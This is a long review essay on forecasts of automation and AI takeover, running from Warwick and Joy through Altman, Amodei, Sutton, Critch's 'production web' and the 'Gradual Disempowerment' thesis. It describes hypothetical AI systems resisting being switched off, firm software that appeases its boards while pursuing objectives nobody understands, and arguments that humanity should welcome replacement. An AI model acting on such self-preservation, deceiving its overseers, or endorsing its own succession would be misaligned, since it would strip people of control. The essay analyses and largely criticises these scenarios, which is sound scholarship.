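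Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, had made a forecast similar to Moravec's in *March of the Machines* (1997), but he was less cheerful about it. He argued that businesses automate because it pays, and armies give their weapons more autonomy because their rivals do. Among machines that modify themselves, those that develop something like a will to survive are more likely to resist being switched off. Warwick concluded that humans would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than people in 10 to 50 years. The five-year prediction failed, and the period for the longer one ends in 2047.

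Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant objected that computers express human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us". That was a fair description of computers in 1997. But Warwick's military argument applies even if each army's weapons obey it perfectly, because each army still has a reason to remove slow human decisions before its enemy does. Two Russian reviewers suggested that people could fight rebellious machines with other machines. This might work, but only if people kept control of the second set, and they would still depend on machines for their safety.

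### Joy's remedy

Joy considered and rejected two ways to live with the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might face the same problems there. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, but Joy thought it could attack the living world, as an immune system can attack the body.

He therefore proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took great effort to create but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy, so the country was safer if it did not develop them. International treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, with new protection for trade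 secrets. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

This precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. America could also give up biological weapons relatively easily, because their military value was doubtful and it already had nuclear ones. Robots and genetic engineering have large commercial uses, as Joy acknowledged, which gives many more people a reason to cheat.

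Chaudhry found Silicon Valley unimpressed. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment impossible and foolish because other countries might develop the technology anyway. A speaker in the panel discussion *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (organism.earth) put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", since even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. This is a good argument against expecting one company or country to stop alone, but a weaker one against a treaty, which is meant to change what rivals can gain by continuing. Merkle also said that markets had worked well so far, but their record with older products is little evidence of how they would handle machines that can replicate.

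### Brown and Duguid's reply

The best-known criticism came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of the Xerox Corporation, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a short reply within weeks, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), and a longer one, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accuse Joy of tunnel vision, saying that he predicts where the technology will go but overlooks the governments, courts, customers and protesters who will change its direction.

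Brown and Duguid's main example is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium plants and family nuclear rockets. In 1974, they write, some experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because accidents, protests, regulation and cost had limited construction. The prospects for genetically modified crops changed even faster. Around 1998 the industry seemed unstoppable, but within a few years it faced boycotts and new rules. Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize got into the food supply.

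Brown and Duguid also challenge Joy on replication, citing the English economist Thomas Malthus. In 1798, Malthus argued that population doubles every 25 years while food supply grows by only a fixed amount over the same period. After 200 years, the population would be 256 times as large, but the food supply only nine times. The population actually grew about sixfold, and farming kept pace, because people had smaller families and found better ways to grow food, which Malthus had not accounted for.

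Brown and Duguid add that nothing can replicate without a suitable environment, and that early artificial replicators would work only in specially controlled ones, so people could stop them by changing those conditions. This argument, which is close to the one about closure and missing parts, is convincing for a robot factory that needs imported chips, but less convincing for a modified virus, whose environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid recognise that the accidental release of an organism would be serious, but think people would organise against it before it threatened everyone.

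They also cite a robotics conference in 2000 where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots will "eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. This shows that Joy's fear was unusual among people who built robots, but it is weak evidence about what will eventually happen, since roboticists knew how limited their current machines were and had no special knowledge of later centuries.

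### Which predictions held

More than a quarter of a century later, neither side has a clean record.

| Forecast from 2000 or 2001 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joy: computers a million times as powerful by 2030 | Roughly right for AI chips, which do about a quadrillion simple calculations a second, though they cost far more than a home computer |
| Joy: the breakthrough to assemblers is likely within 20 years | Wrong |
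| Brown and Duguid: useful nanotechnology systems are probably decades away | Right, if this means molecular machines of Drexler's kind |
| Brown and Duguid: common sense will lie beyond robots "for a long time to come" | Right for about two decades; language models have since overtaken much of it |
| Brown and Duguid: software agents will complement people because they lack judgement and tacit understanding | Increasingly doubtful for office work, stronger for manual work |

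Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine that could use language and learn like a five-year-old. That was a reasonable description of the machines of 2000, but they were wrong to treat it as a reason for calm, because this limitation would protect people only as long as it lasted.

They also said that artificial life would be no threat to society until machines could debate, sing in a choir, survive a committee meeting, join a union, pass a law or organise a cartel. The list mixes abilities with legal standing. Computers can now debate, and in simulations pricing programs have learned to keep prices high together without being told to. No machine can join a union or vote in a parliament, but it could have great influence by drafting the laws that members vote on.

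Some of Brown and Duguid's historical examples have also held up better than others. Nuclear power remained far below the old forecasts, but during the same decades the superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons despite protests and treaties. The example therefore shows that society can slow a technology when customers have cheaper alternatives and neighbours can object, but military rivals face different pressures. Genetically modified crops recovered from the opposition to them. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019, although most of Europe still grew very little. Opposition changed where people grew the crops, which is useful if the danger is local but doesn't help much against something that can spread.

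### Can society adapt in time?

Brown and Duguid reject the idea that technology races ahead while society falls behind, because they think each constantly shapes the other. But two things can influence each other and still change at different speeds. A parliament may strongly influence AI and still take years to pass a law, while companies release new models every few months.

If a response takes two years, a danger that doubles every year grows fourfold in that time. One that doubles every month grows nearly 17-million-fold, unless it runs out of room or materials first. The population Malthus worried about doubled slowly enough for people to change their farming and family size over generations. Brown and Duguid's other example is the wave of new American institutions in the early twentieth century, from antitrust laws to the Red Cross, which followed decades of industrial upheaval. Society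 survived, but many people suffered in the meantime.

Adapting after a disaster therefore protects humanity only if the first disaster leaves enough people and institutions to respond. Covid-19 vaccines arrived extraordinarily quickly, within a year of the virus, but by then the official death toll was approaching two million. The StarLink case has the same limit. The threat of huge costs makes companies careful, but if the living world were destroyed, nobody would be left to sue, and as Joy notes, no company could pay for the destruction.

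Joy is closer to Brown and Duguid on remedies than they suggest. They describe his solution as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, and call for new institutions instead. Joy wanted that refusal, but he also wanted treaties and inspectors, which are institutions. Brown and Duguid call warnings like his "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because an alarmed society may prevent the disaster. If so, their confidence depends partly on people taking Joy seriously, since a public that expected society to respond automatically would have less reason to respond.

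### Garreau's three scenarios

The journalist Joel Garreau organised this debate into three scenarios in his book *Radical Evolution* (2005). In Heaven, which Kurzweil represents, accelerating technology frees people from illness and death. In Hell, which Joy represents, the technology destroys humanity. The chapter *Prevail* describes the third scenario through Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality.

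Prevail is based on rejecting an assumption the other two scenarios share, that a smooth curve of technical progress will produce an equally smooth curve in human affairs, so it isn't a midpoint between them. In this scenario, people muddle through, slow some changes and speed up others, and use technology for purposes its inventors didn't foresee. Lanier would measure progress by the connections between people instead of the number of transistors. He also expected bad software to limit the machines, and said in all seriousness that unless code improved, intelligent nanobots would run for only nanoseconds between crashes.

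Garreau concedes that all three scenarios rest partly on faith, as his evidence for Prevail shows. He cites Britain's resistance to Nazi Germany, but also Exodus, *Huckleberry Finn* and *Casablanca*. His choice of examples reflects a hopeful form of the good-story bias, since people tell more stories about underdogs who won than about those who lost. The chapter opens in a part of New Mexico that Spain took from the Pueblo Indians, who also resisted but did not keep control of their land.

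Garreau makes the scenario more useful by listing signs that it is coming true. One is that researchers voluntarily give up work they consider too dangerous. This has happened in some cases. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had hoped to make "mirror" bacteria, warned against creating these cells, which would be built from reversed versions of life's molecules. Another sign is that software fails to keep pace with hardware, which has not happened. The writer Vernor Vinge told Garreau that if people were still struggling to write software in 2012 or 2015, it would be a bad sign for anyone who expected superhuman machines soon. They were still struggling then, but by the mid-2020s AI was writing a great deal of software. The delay gave people an extra decade to prepare, but they still needed to do so.

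### Geraci's religious parallel

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that forecasts like Moravec's owe much of their appeal to an older kind of story, the Jewish and Christian apocalypse. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of the early apocalypses: believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) finds the same elements in Moravec and Kurzweil. They object that the human body learns slowly and dies, and they predict that evolution will inevitably replace this world with a better one, which people will enter by copying their minds into machines. Both also expect computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

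The pattern fits some people better than others. Geraci notes that Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Joy's essay describes a catastrophe but no paradise, and Geraci cites it among the criticisms of this kind of faith. In Japan, by contrast, robots could have a religious meaning without replacing humanity. In Shinto tradition, objects as well as living things have sacred power, and in the early days of industrial robots some factories held Shinto ceremonies to welcome them.

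Geraci shows that these forecasts have influence whether or not they are accurate. Kurzweil testified to the US Congress in favour of nanotechnology funding, which Congress then doubled, and in 2009 Google helped pay for a "Singularity University" based on his ideas. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. The survey recruited people partly through a robotics website, so it doesn't measure how many of the public had read such books.

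In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) he goes further, arguing that the religious parallel casts doubt on the forecasts themselves, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. That record is evidence against predictions of paradise by a certain date. It is much weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. A forecast can also have religious echoes and still be partly right. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells imagined a world war fought with "atomic bombs" and followed by a peaceful new order. Atomic bombs were first used in war 31 years later, but no such order followed.

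An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The religious pattern is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts have it more often than true ones. Suppose a forecast has a 20 percent chance of being true based on other evidence, and the pattern appears in 80 percent of false forecasts but only 40 percent of true ones. Finding the pattern would then lower the chance to about 11 percent. Nobody has measured these rates, and if they were equal, the chance would stay at 20 percent.

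Geraci accepts that measurable trends in computing are better evidence than visions, but objects that exponential growth can't continue forever. But the growth need only continue until machines can do what people do. In 2018 he also doubted that Kurzweil's work at Google on automatic email replies was a step towards godlike machines. Within about five years, programs that predict text were writing essays and computer code as well as emails. They were still far from godlike, but the example of email replies no longer supports his claim that Moravec's vision was little closer to being realised than in the 1980s.

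The thesis is most useful for separating the claims within the forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil present machine intelligence, the copying of minds, immortality and the resurrection of the dead as parts of a single future, and the religious pattern may explain why the combination feels natural. Each claim needs its own evidence, and finding digital resurrection absurd doesn't settle whether robots will be able to build robots.

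## Sam Altman's forecast of robots that build robots, and older hopes of abundance

Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2025 he wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that superintelligence was close and that its arrival would feel "impressive but manageable". The "singularity" is a common name for the point when machines improve too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Altman expects it to be gentle because people quickly get used to each new wonder. The post is a short and unusually explicit statement of the utopian hypothesis, and Altman has the money to pursue it.

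### The first million robots

Altman describes several processes that speed themselves up. AI helps researchers build better AI, and its earnings pay for more data centres. Companies might have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but those robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which would build chip plants and more data centres. As this work was automated, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

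Under the plan, humanoid robots could take over existing mines and factories, so nobody would have to fit a complete set of machines into 100 tons, as NASA's lunar seed required. But the robots would have to supply all the labour, including work that relies on the tacit knowledge of chip engineers.

A million robots running day and night would work only as many hours as about four million full-time workers, in a world with more than three billion workers. Most of their parts would have to come from factories with human staff until the robots had multiplied many times, and forecasters disagree about how fast that could happen.

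Altman also expected AI systems to find new insights in 2026, which they have done. By October he was discussing OpenAI's proofs of hard mathematical problems (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). His forecast for robots is running behind the one for insights. He suggested 2027 for robots that can do tasks in the real world, but in July 2026 he said that their "ChatGPT moment", when the public takes them up, was two to three years away (Long Yue, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the interview).

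### Who gets the output

Robots that make robots would benefit people only if four things happened:

1. Machines produce far more than people do now, with little or no human labour.
2. The machines keep doing what people want.
3. People who no longer earn wages still get a share of the output.
4. People find something worth doing with their time.

Sharing the output needs politics as well as technology, because people must still decide who owns the machines and what the owners owe everyone else. Altman accepts this, writing that abundant intelligence and energy could bring almost anything else, given "good governance". He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and then wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

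But access is different from ownership. A free AI doctor is a great help to someone with no income, but that person still has to pay rent, and cheaper robots don't make city land cheaper. Customers also benefit from falling costs only if firms compete by lowering their prices.

Suppose a country of 100 people produces 100 units of goods a year. Robots raise this to 1,000 units, and wages fall to nothing. If five people own all the robots, the other 95 have no income, although average income has risen tenfold. A tax of 10 percent on output, shared equally, would give everybody one unit, which is the old average. Abundance therefore means the owners could support everyone by giving up a small share of output, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The 95 would still have to win a vote for the tax, and they could no longer threaten to strike.

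OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests ways to share the gains from AI. According to Fortune (2026), they include a four-day week without a pay cut and a public wealth fund that gives every American a stake in AI's growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that the proposal doesn't specify how to fill the fund. Altman suggested a way in 2021, when he proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. Unlike a four-day week, this would change who owns the machines. If the public kept the shares, it would own about 22 percent of the companies after ten years and more than half after 28.

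The critic Eryk Salvaggio treats OpenAI's policy document as self-promotion in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026). OpenAI does gain from looking responsible, but an annual levy on shares would cost its investors a great deal, so a better test of its sincerity is whether it campaigns for one. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says Altman presents AI as "all upside". That is unfair, since he expects "whole classes of jobs going away" and says that some things will go really wrong, though he is vague about the remedy. His June 2026 post on the subject, written with OpenAI's chief scientist, has no detailed roadmap either, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* notes. By August he was expressing fears that control of AI could become too concentrated (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman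 voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

Ownership is already concentrated. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes an estimate that if the company were worth $2 trillion, seven founders would own about 10 percent of it and some 5,300 employees about 17 percent, an average of $62 million per employee. The market valued the company at rather less, but the percentages would be the same.

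### From Aristotle's looms to Keynes's grandchildren

The hope is much older than computers. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined tools that did their own work on command, such as shuttles that wove cloth and plectrums that played the lyre. Master craftsmen would then need no assistants, he wrote, and masters would need no slaves. Aristotle was explaining why he thought slavery necessary, so he didn't consider whether the slaves would be freed or left hungry, which would depend on who owned the tools.

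In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) looked a century ahead. He popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" and thought the problem would be temporary. Capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply about sevenfold in a hundred years, and technical efficiency was also rising. He therefore predicted that, without major wars or much population growth, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030.

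Keynes expected people to take much of this gain as leisure. He divided needs into absolute ones, such as food and warmth, and relative ones, which people satisfy by outdoing their neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things. They would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because they would feel restless without any.

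Economists have since checked the forecast for the United States (Friedman 2015, *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*), Britain (Crafts 2021, *The 15-Hour Week*) and Switzerland (Avenir Suisse, *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*).

| | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | United States: on course for 8 times; Britain: just over 5 times by 2011; Switzerland: about 6 times |
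| Working week | 15 hours | United States: 47 hours in 1930, just under 39 in 1970, 38.5 in 2012 |
| Share of a man's waking life in paid work, from age 20 | None | Britain: 38.5 percent in 1931, 22.8 percent in 2011 |

Friedman blames inequality for the missing leisure. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year over the next four decades. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed. Most families never received the eightfold gain, so they had less reason to cut their hours.

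The dates fit, but inequality can't be the whole explanation. Crafts found that by 2014 highly educated British men were doing 332 minutes of paid work a day, compared with 318 for the least educated, although they could better afford time off. Crafts also found that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more hours outside paid work over his lifetime than one in 1931. Over two thirds of the increase came in retirement, which Keynes had not discussed. People need savings for a long retirement, which is one reason to keep working full weeks before then.

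This record gives Altman some support, since output multiplied and people found what he calls "new things to do and new things to want". But the generations Keynes wrote about got most of their share by selling labour that employers needed. If machines did all the work, people would lose that way of sharing in the gains, so the twentieth century can't show that the gains would spread again.

### Dario Amodei before and after

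Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written both a utopian essay and a worried one. In the utopian one, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he hoped that AI far cleverer than any expert would defeat most diseases within five to ten years and lift billions of people out of poverty. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was growth of 20 percent a year, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, the $2,000 he gives for the region would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so the region would need the full ten years to come close.

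Altman was less confident about the economy than about medicine. He thought human labour would keep its value for a while, especially in the physical world, but that in the long run AI would become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentioned a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, but did not claim to know which would work.

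In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts the same long-run picture but expects the trouble sooner, and sees it as a danger to democracy as well as to incomes. He argues that governments ultimately listen to ordinary citizens because the economy can't run without them. If it could, a small group of very rich people might control policy. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2 percent of American output, or some $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion.

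Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading company Robinhood, replied that the real apocalypse was concentrated wealth, not the one Amodei feared. Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, agrees with Tenev about the danger but notes that Robinhood would profit if small investors could buy into AI start-ups. Tenev and Amodei disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Amodei's essay has a long section on wealth and power.

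In June 2026 Amodei added specific policies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" and proposes insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. If demand for labour falls permanently, he proposes long-term income support or capital accounts for everyone. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for the support.

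The timing of these policies matters more than their cost. If Amodei is right about why governments listen to citizens, people have the most bargaining power while the economy still needs their work. Shares they already own would protect them better than a promise of later payments, which the machines' owners might vote down once they no longer needed anyone's work. A determined government could confiscate the shares too, but taking something from people is usually harder than not giving it to them.

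### When nobody can mend the machine

The underground society in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" provides for everyone equally. Each person lives alone in an identical small room, with buttons for food, music, clothes and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, is content with this life. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's Mending Apparatus drags him back.

Then small things start to go wrong. The music has odd gasps in it, the bath water stinks and the fruit is mouldy. People complain to a committee and then get used to each fault. By this time nobody understands the whole Machine, since each worker knows only a part. Finally the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. The Machine stops, and the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno. Humanity survives only because some outcasts have been living on the surface.

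Forster's Machine isn't self-sustaining, and a better one would repair its own repair system. But people would need to know they had such a machine before they could safely let their own skills go, and for years a system that repairs 99 percent of its faults looks much like one that repairs them all. Nearly everyone today also depends on power grids and chip plants they couldn't repair. This is fairly safe because some people can repair them and the world has many separate grids, whereas Forster's people have one Machine and no engineers.

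In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that advanced AI would not want to get rid of people. He thinks people are useful to AI because they already work late into the night to build data centres, make chips and mine rare minerals. He also thinks AI and people suit different places, since people need the warm, wet surface of the Earth, while AI would do better in space, where energy is practically unlimited.

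Stock then asks how an AI that did want to be rid of people would do it. It would wait about a century while people handed over transport, factories, housework and science to machines. Then it would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. Forster's story ends the same way, except that Stock's AI does it deliberately. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, and means the scenario partly as a challenge to readers who do expect doom.

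His argument from usefulness describes the present well, but like Samuel Butler's, it holds only for a limited time, because in Stock's own scenario robots learn to do everything that people now do. The argument from space is better because it doesn't depend on human labour. But the mines, power stations and factories are on Earth, so machines would need the Earth's resources before they could leave. Computers are also hard to cool in a vacuum, where they can lose heat only by radiating it. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit, at room temperature, would need at least a square kilometre of radiator panels.

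### What people would do all day

Even if the machines work, stay under human control and produce wealth that everyone shares, people would still have to decide how to live without needing to work. Keynes called this humanity's "permanent problem" and viewed it "with dread". He thought evolution had shaped people to struggle for a living, and he feared a general nervous breakdown when they no longer had to. He saw the idle rich as an early example of such a life, and judged that most of them had failed disastrously at it.

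The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is written as lectures by a fictional version of himself. He argues that losing paid work is the shallow part of the problem. Someone without a job can still exercise to stay fit, study to learn and bring up children. But if technology reached its limits, a pill could keep people fit, a brain treatment could give them knowledge and a robot might be a better parent. People would then have almost no need to do anything as a means to an end.

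Bostrom thinks much would remain for people, including pleasure and rich experiences such as the enjoyment of beauty. They could do things for their own sake, or take on artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also depend on other people. If a friend wants you to come to her wedding, a robot can't go in your place. Altman relies on the same idea when he says that people care about one another and not much about machines. Amodei illustrates the point about artificial purposes with his own hobbies, which include getting faster at cycling up a mountain, though he knows that others are much faster.

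The evidence about people who don't work is mixed. Crafts reports that leisure in retirement contributes to high life satisfaction among old people, which counts against Keynes's dread. But unemployed people tend to be less satisfied than those with jobs, even after researchers allow for their lost income. Retired people usually feel they have earned their rest, while unemployed people often feel that others look down on them. If that explains the gap, much of the unhappiness could fade once nobody had to work, though no society has yet tried this.

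Many people value being needed, and a life of chosen projects would still lack that. Bostrom takes this loss seriously but thinks the gains could outweigh it. Some people will disagree, and a rich society could let them keep certain kinds of work for humans, but only if people still make the rules.

### People who would welcome succession

Altman and Amodei think the future goes well if people flourish in it. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), uses a broader standard. Since 2023, he has argued in talks and interviews that people should prepare for machines to succeed them, not resist it.

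Sutton argues from four premises that AI, or people greatly enhanced by technology, will take over. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so it can't agree to stop this. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't halt at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He adds that this could be a success for humanity, because until now life has only copied itself, and people would be the first to design minds that they understand and can improve. Like Hans Moravec, he suggests that we could regard them as our offspring.

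The premise about power is the weakest. Shareholders routinely employ people cleverer than themselves and remain in charge because the law protects what they own. A much larger gap in intelligence might overcome such protections, but that needs a separate argument. Even a sound proof that machines will replace humanity wouldn't make that outcome welcome, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it wrong to see a doctor.

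Other supporters give moral reasons. In a 2017 paper, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if artificial beings could have much better lives than ours, and the world couldn't support both them and us, people should make way for them. This view is attractively impartial. If a machine can suffer, love and enjoy music, it seems arbitrary to value its life less because it runs on silicon.

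Giving machines equal moral weight doesn't give them a right to other people's homes. A family can't evict a house's owners just because it would enjoy the house more. People alive now have plans, children and claims, and most haven't agreed to being replaced. People and machines might also be able to share the world. If Stock is right about the room in space, Shiller's condition that the world can't support both may never hold.

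The writer Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor" to humanity, and would hand over the future only to a machine that was conscious and could keep developing new abilities and values. George Eliot's unconscious machines would fail his test. A real system that talked about its feelings might fail too, because models learn to talk that way from human writing whether or not they feel anything. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a system has feelings, and until somebody does, people who hope for a worthy successor have a strong reason to want humans to stay in charge.

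## The argument that people lose their place through the economy

Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella discuss a future in which people knowingly let machines replace them. Humanity could also lose its place without anyone choosing this or any machine rebelling. Firms would automate to keep up with competitors, and governments to keep up with rivals, until very little depended on people.

### The production web

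Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described one way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a web post from March 2021. In his story, companies start selling software that helps managers run a business, and the software turns out to do nearly all the managers' work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. These firms come to include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials, and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms, and most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

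For a long time people benefit from this, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make the firms hard to challenge in court, since courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the web's facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

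Critch tells the story several times with the steps in a different order. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract them and boom, so strict countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, which would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little if a competitor took over its customers. He therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure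 as well as make each AI system safe.

The fastest version takes about two years and is much less believable. In it, factories take six hours to assemble, and each builds five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. By comparison, NASA's lunar seed would have needed a working year to make a single copy.

Even the slow versions of the argument are incomplete, because an automated firm still has shareholders. If its software faithfully served them, the firm would spend its profits on what they wanted, which presumably includes food and air. Critch answers that training has given the software objectives that nobody fully understands, so even the boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. The argument therefore depends on badly aligned AI in many firms at once, as well as on competition. A weaker version works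 without badly aligned AI. A firm can serve its shareholders well and still poison other people's water, as some firms do today, and a government that can't keep up with the firms can't stop them.

### Why institutions have served people

Critch's story is mostly about companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the economy, the state and culture. They think these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. This second reason is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people. Tyrannies have done terrible things despite this dependence, but they still needed people to staff them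 and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet basic needs.

People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customers have money because they work too. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. If machines did the work, wages would stop reaching most people, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want. Firms would switch to machines because they can copy a trained AI system in moments, while a person needs years of training and the protection of labour law. The switch could also speed itself up. People won't spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, and employers won't pay to teach it, so both come to rely on the machine sooner.

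States have needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. That need gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights. It also limited what rulers could do, since police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that limit, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens without losing that revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

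The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments treat them fairly well because they vote. But pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when nearly everyone does little paid work.

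The argument about culture is the least familiar. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them. Until now, an idea that ruined all its believers died out with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken once AI systems can write, recommend and respond to one another's work. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and models from other companies now show the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but the behaviour survived partly because machines reproduce it easily. People may also turn to endlessly patient AI friends and advisers, and so let machines influence more of what they believe.

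For each system, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Incomes rise, but people own and decide a shrinking share | AI firms outbid people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
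| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out policy | The state treats people as a nuisance and can suppress any protest |
| Culture | Human art flourishes on the margins of a mostly machine-made culture | Machines spread ideas that harm people and override their judgement |

Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because most of the usual measures would look excellent, with high growth and low crime. Even under absolute disempowerment, some things might be cheap, so a person could have endless entertainment but not enough to eat.

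### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let the three systems check one another can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could use its profits to persuade voters and legislators that automation should go faster, and then earn more from the result.

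Using one system to repair another can also make people more dependent on the system doing the repair. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but people now depend on the government for their income, while it no longer depends on taxing their earnings. They lose their economic influence over the state just when they most need its support. Giving the state power to regulate harmful machine-made culture has a similar drawback, because it lets officials decide what people may read.

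Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies. Statisticians could measure AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI systems' revenue and limit what the systems may own. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the more a firm or country gains by evading it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

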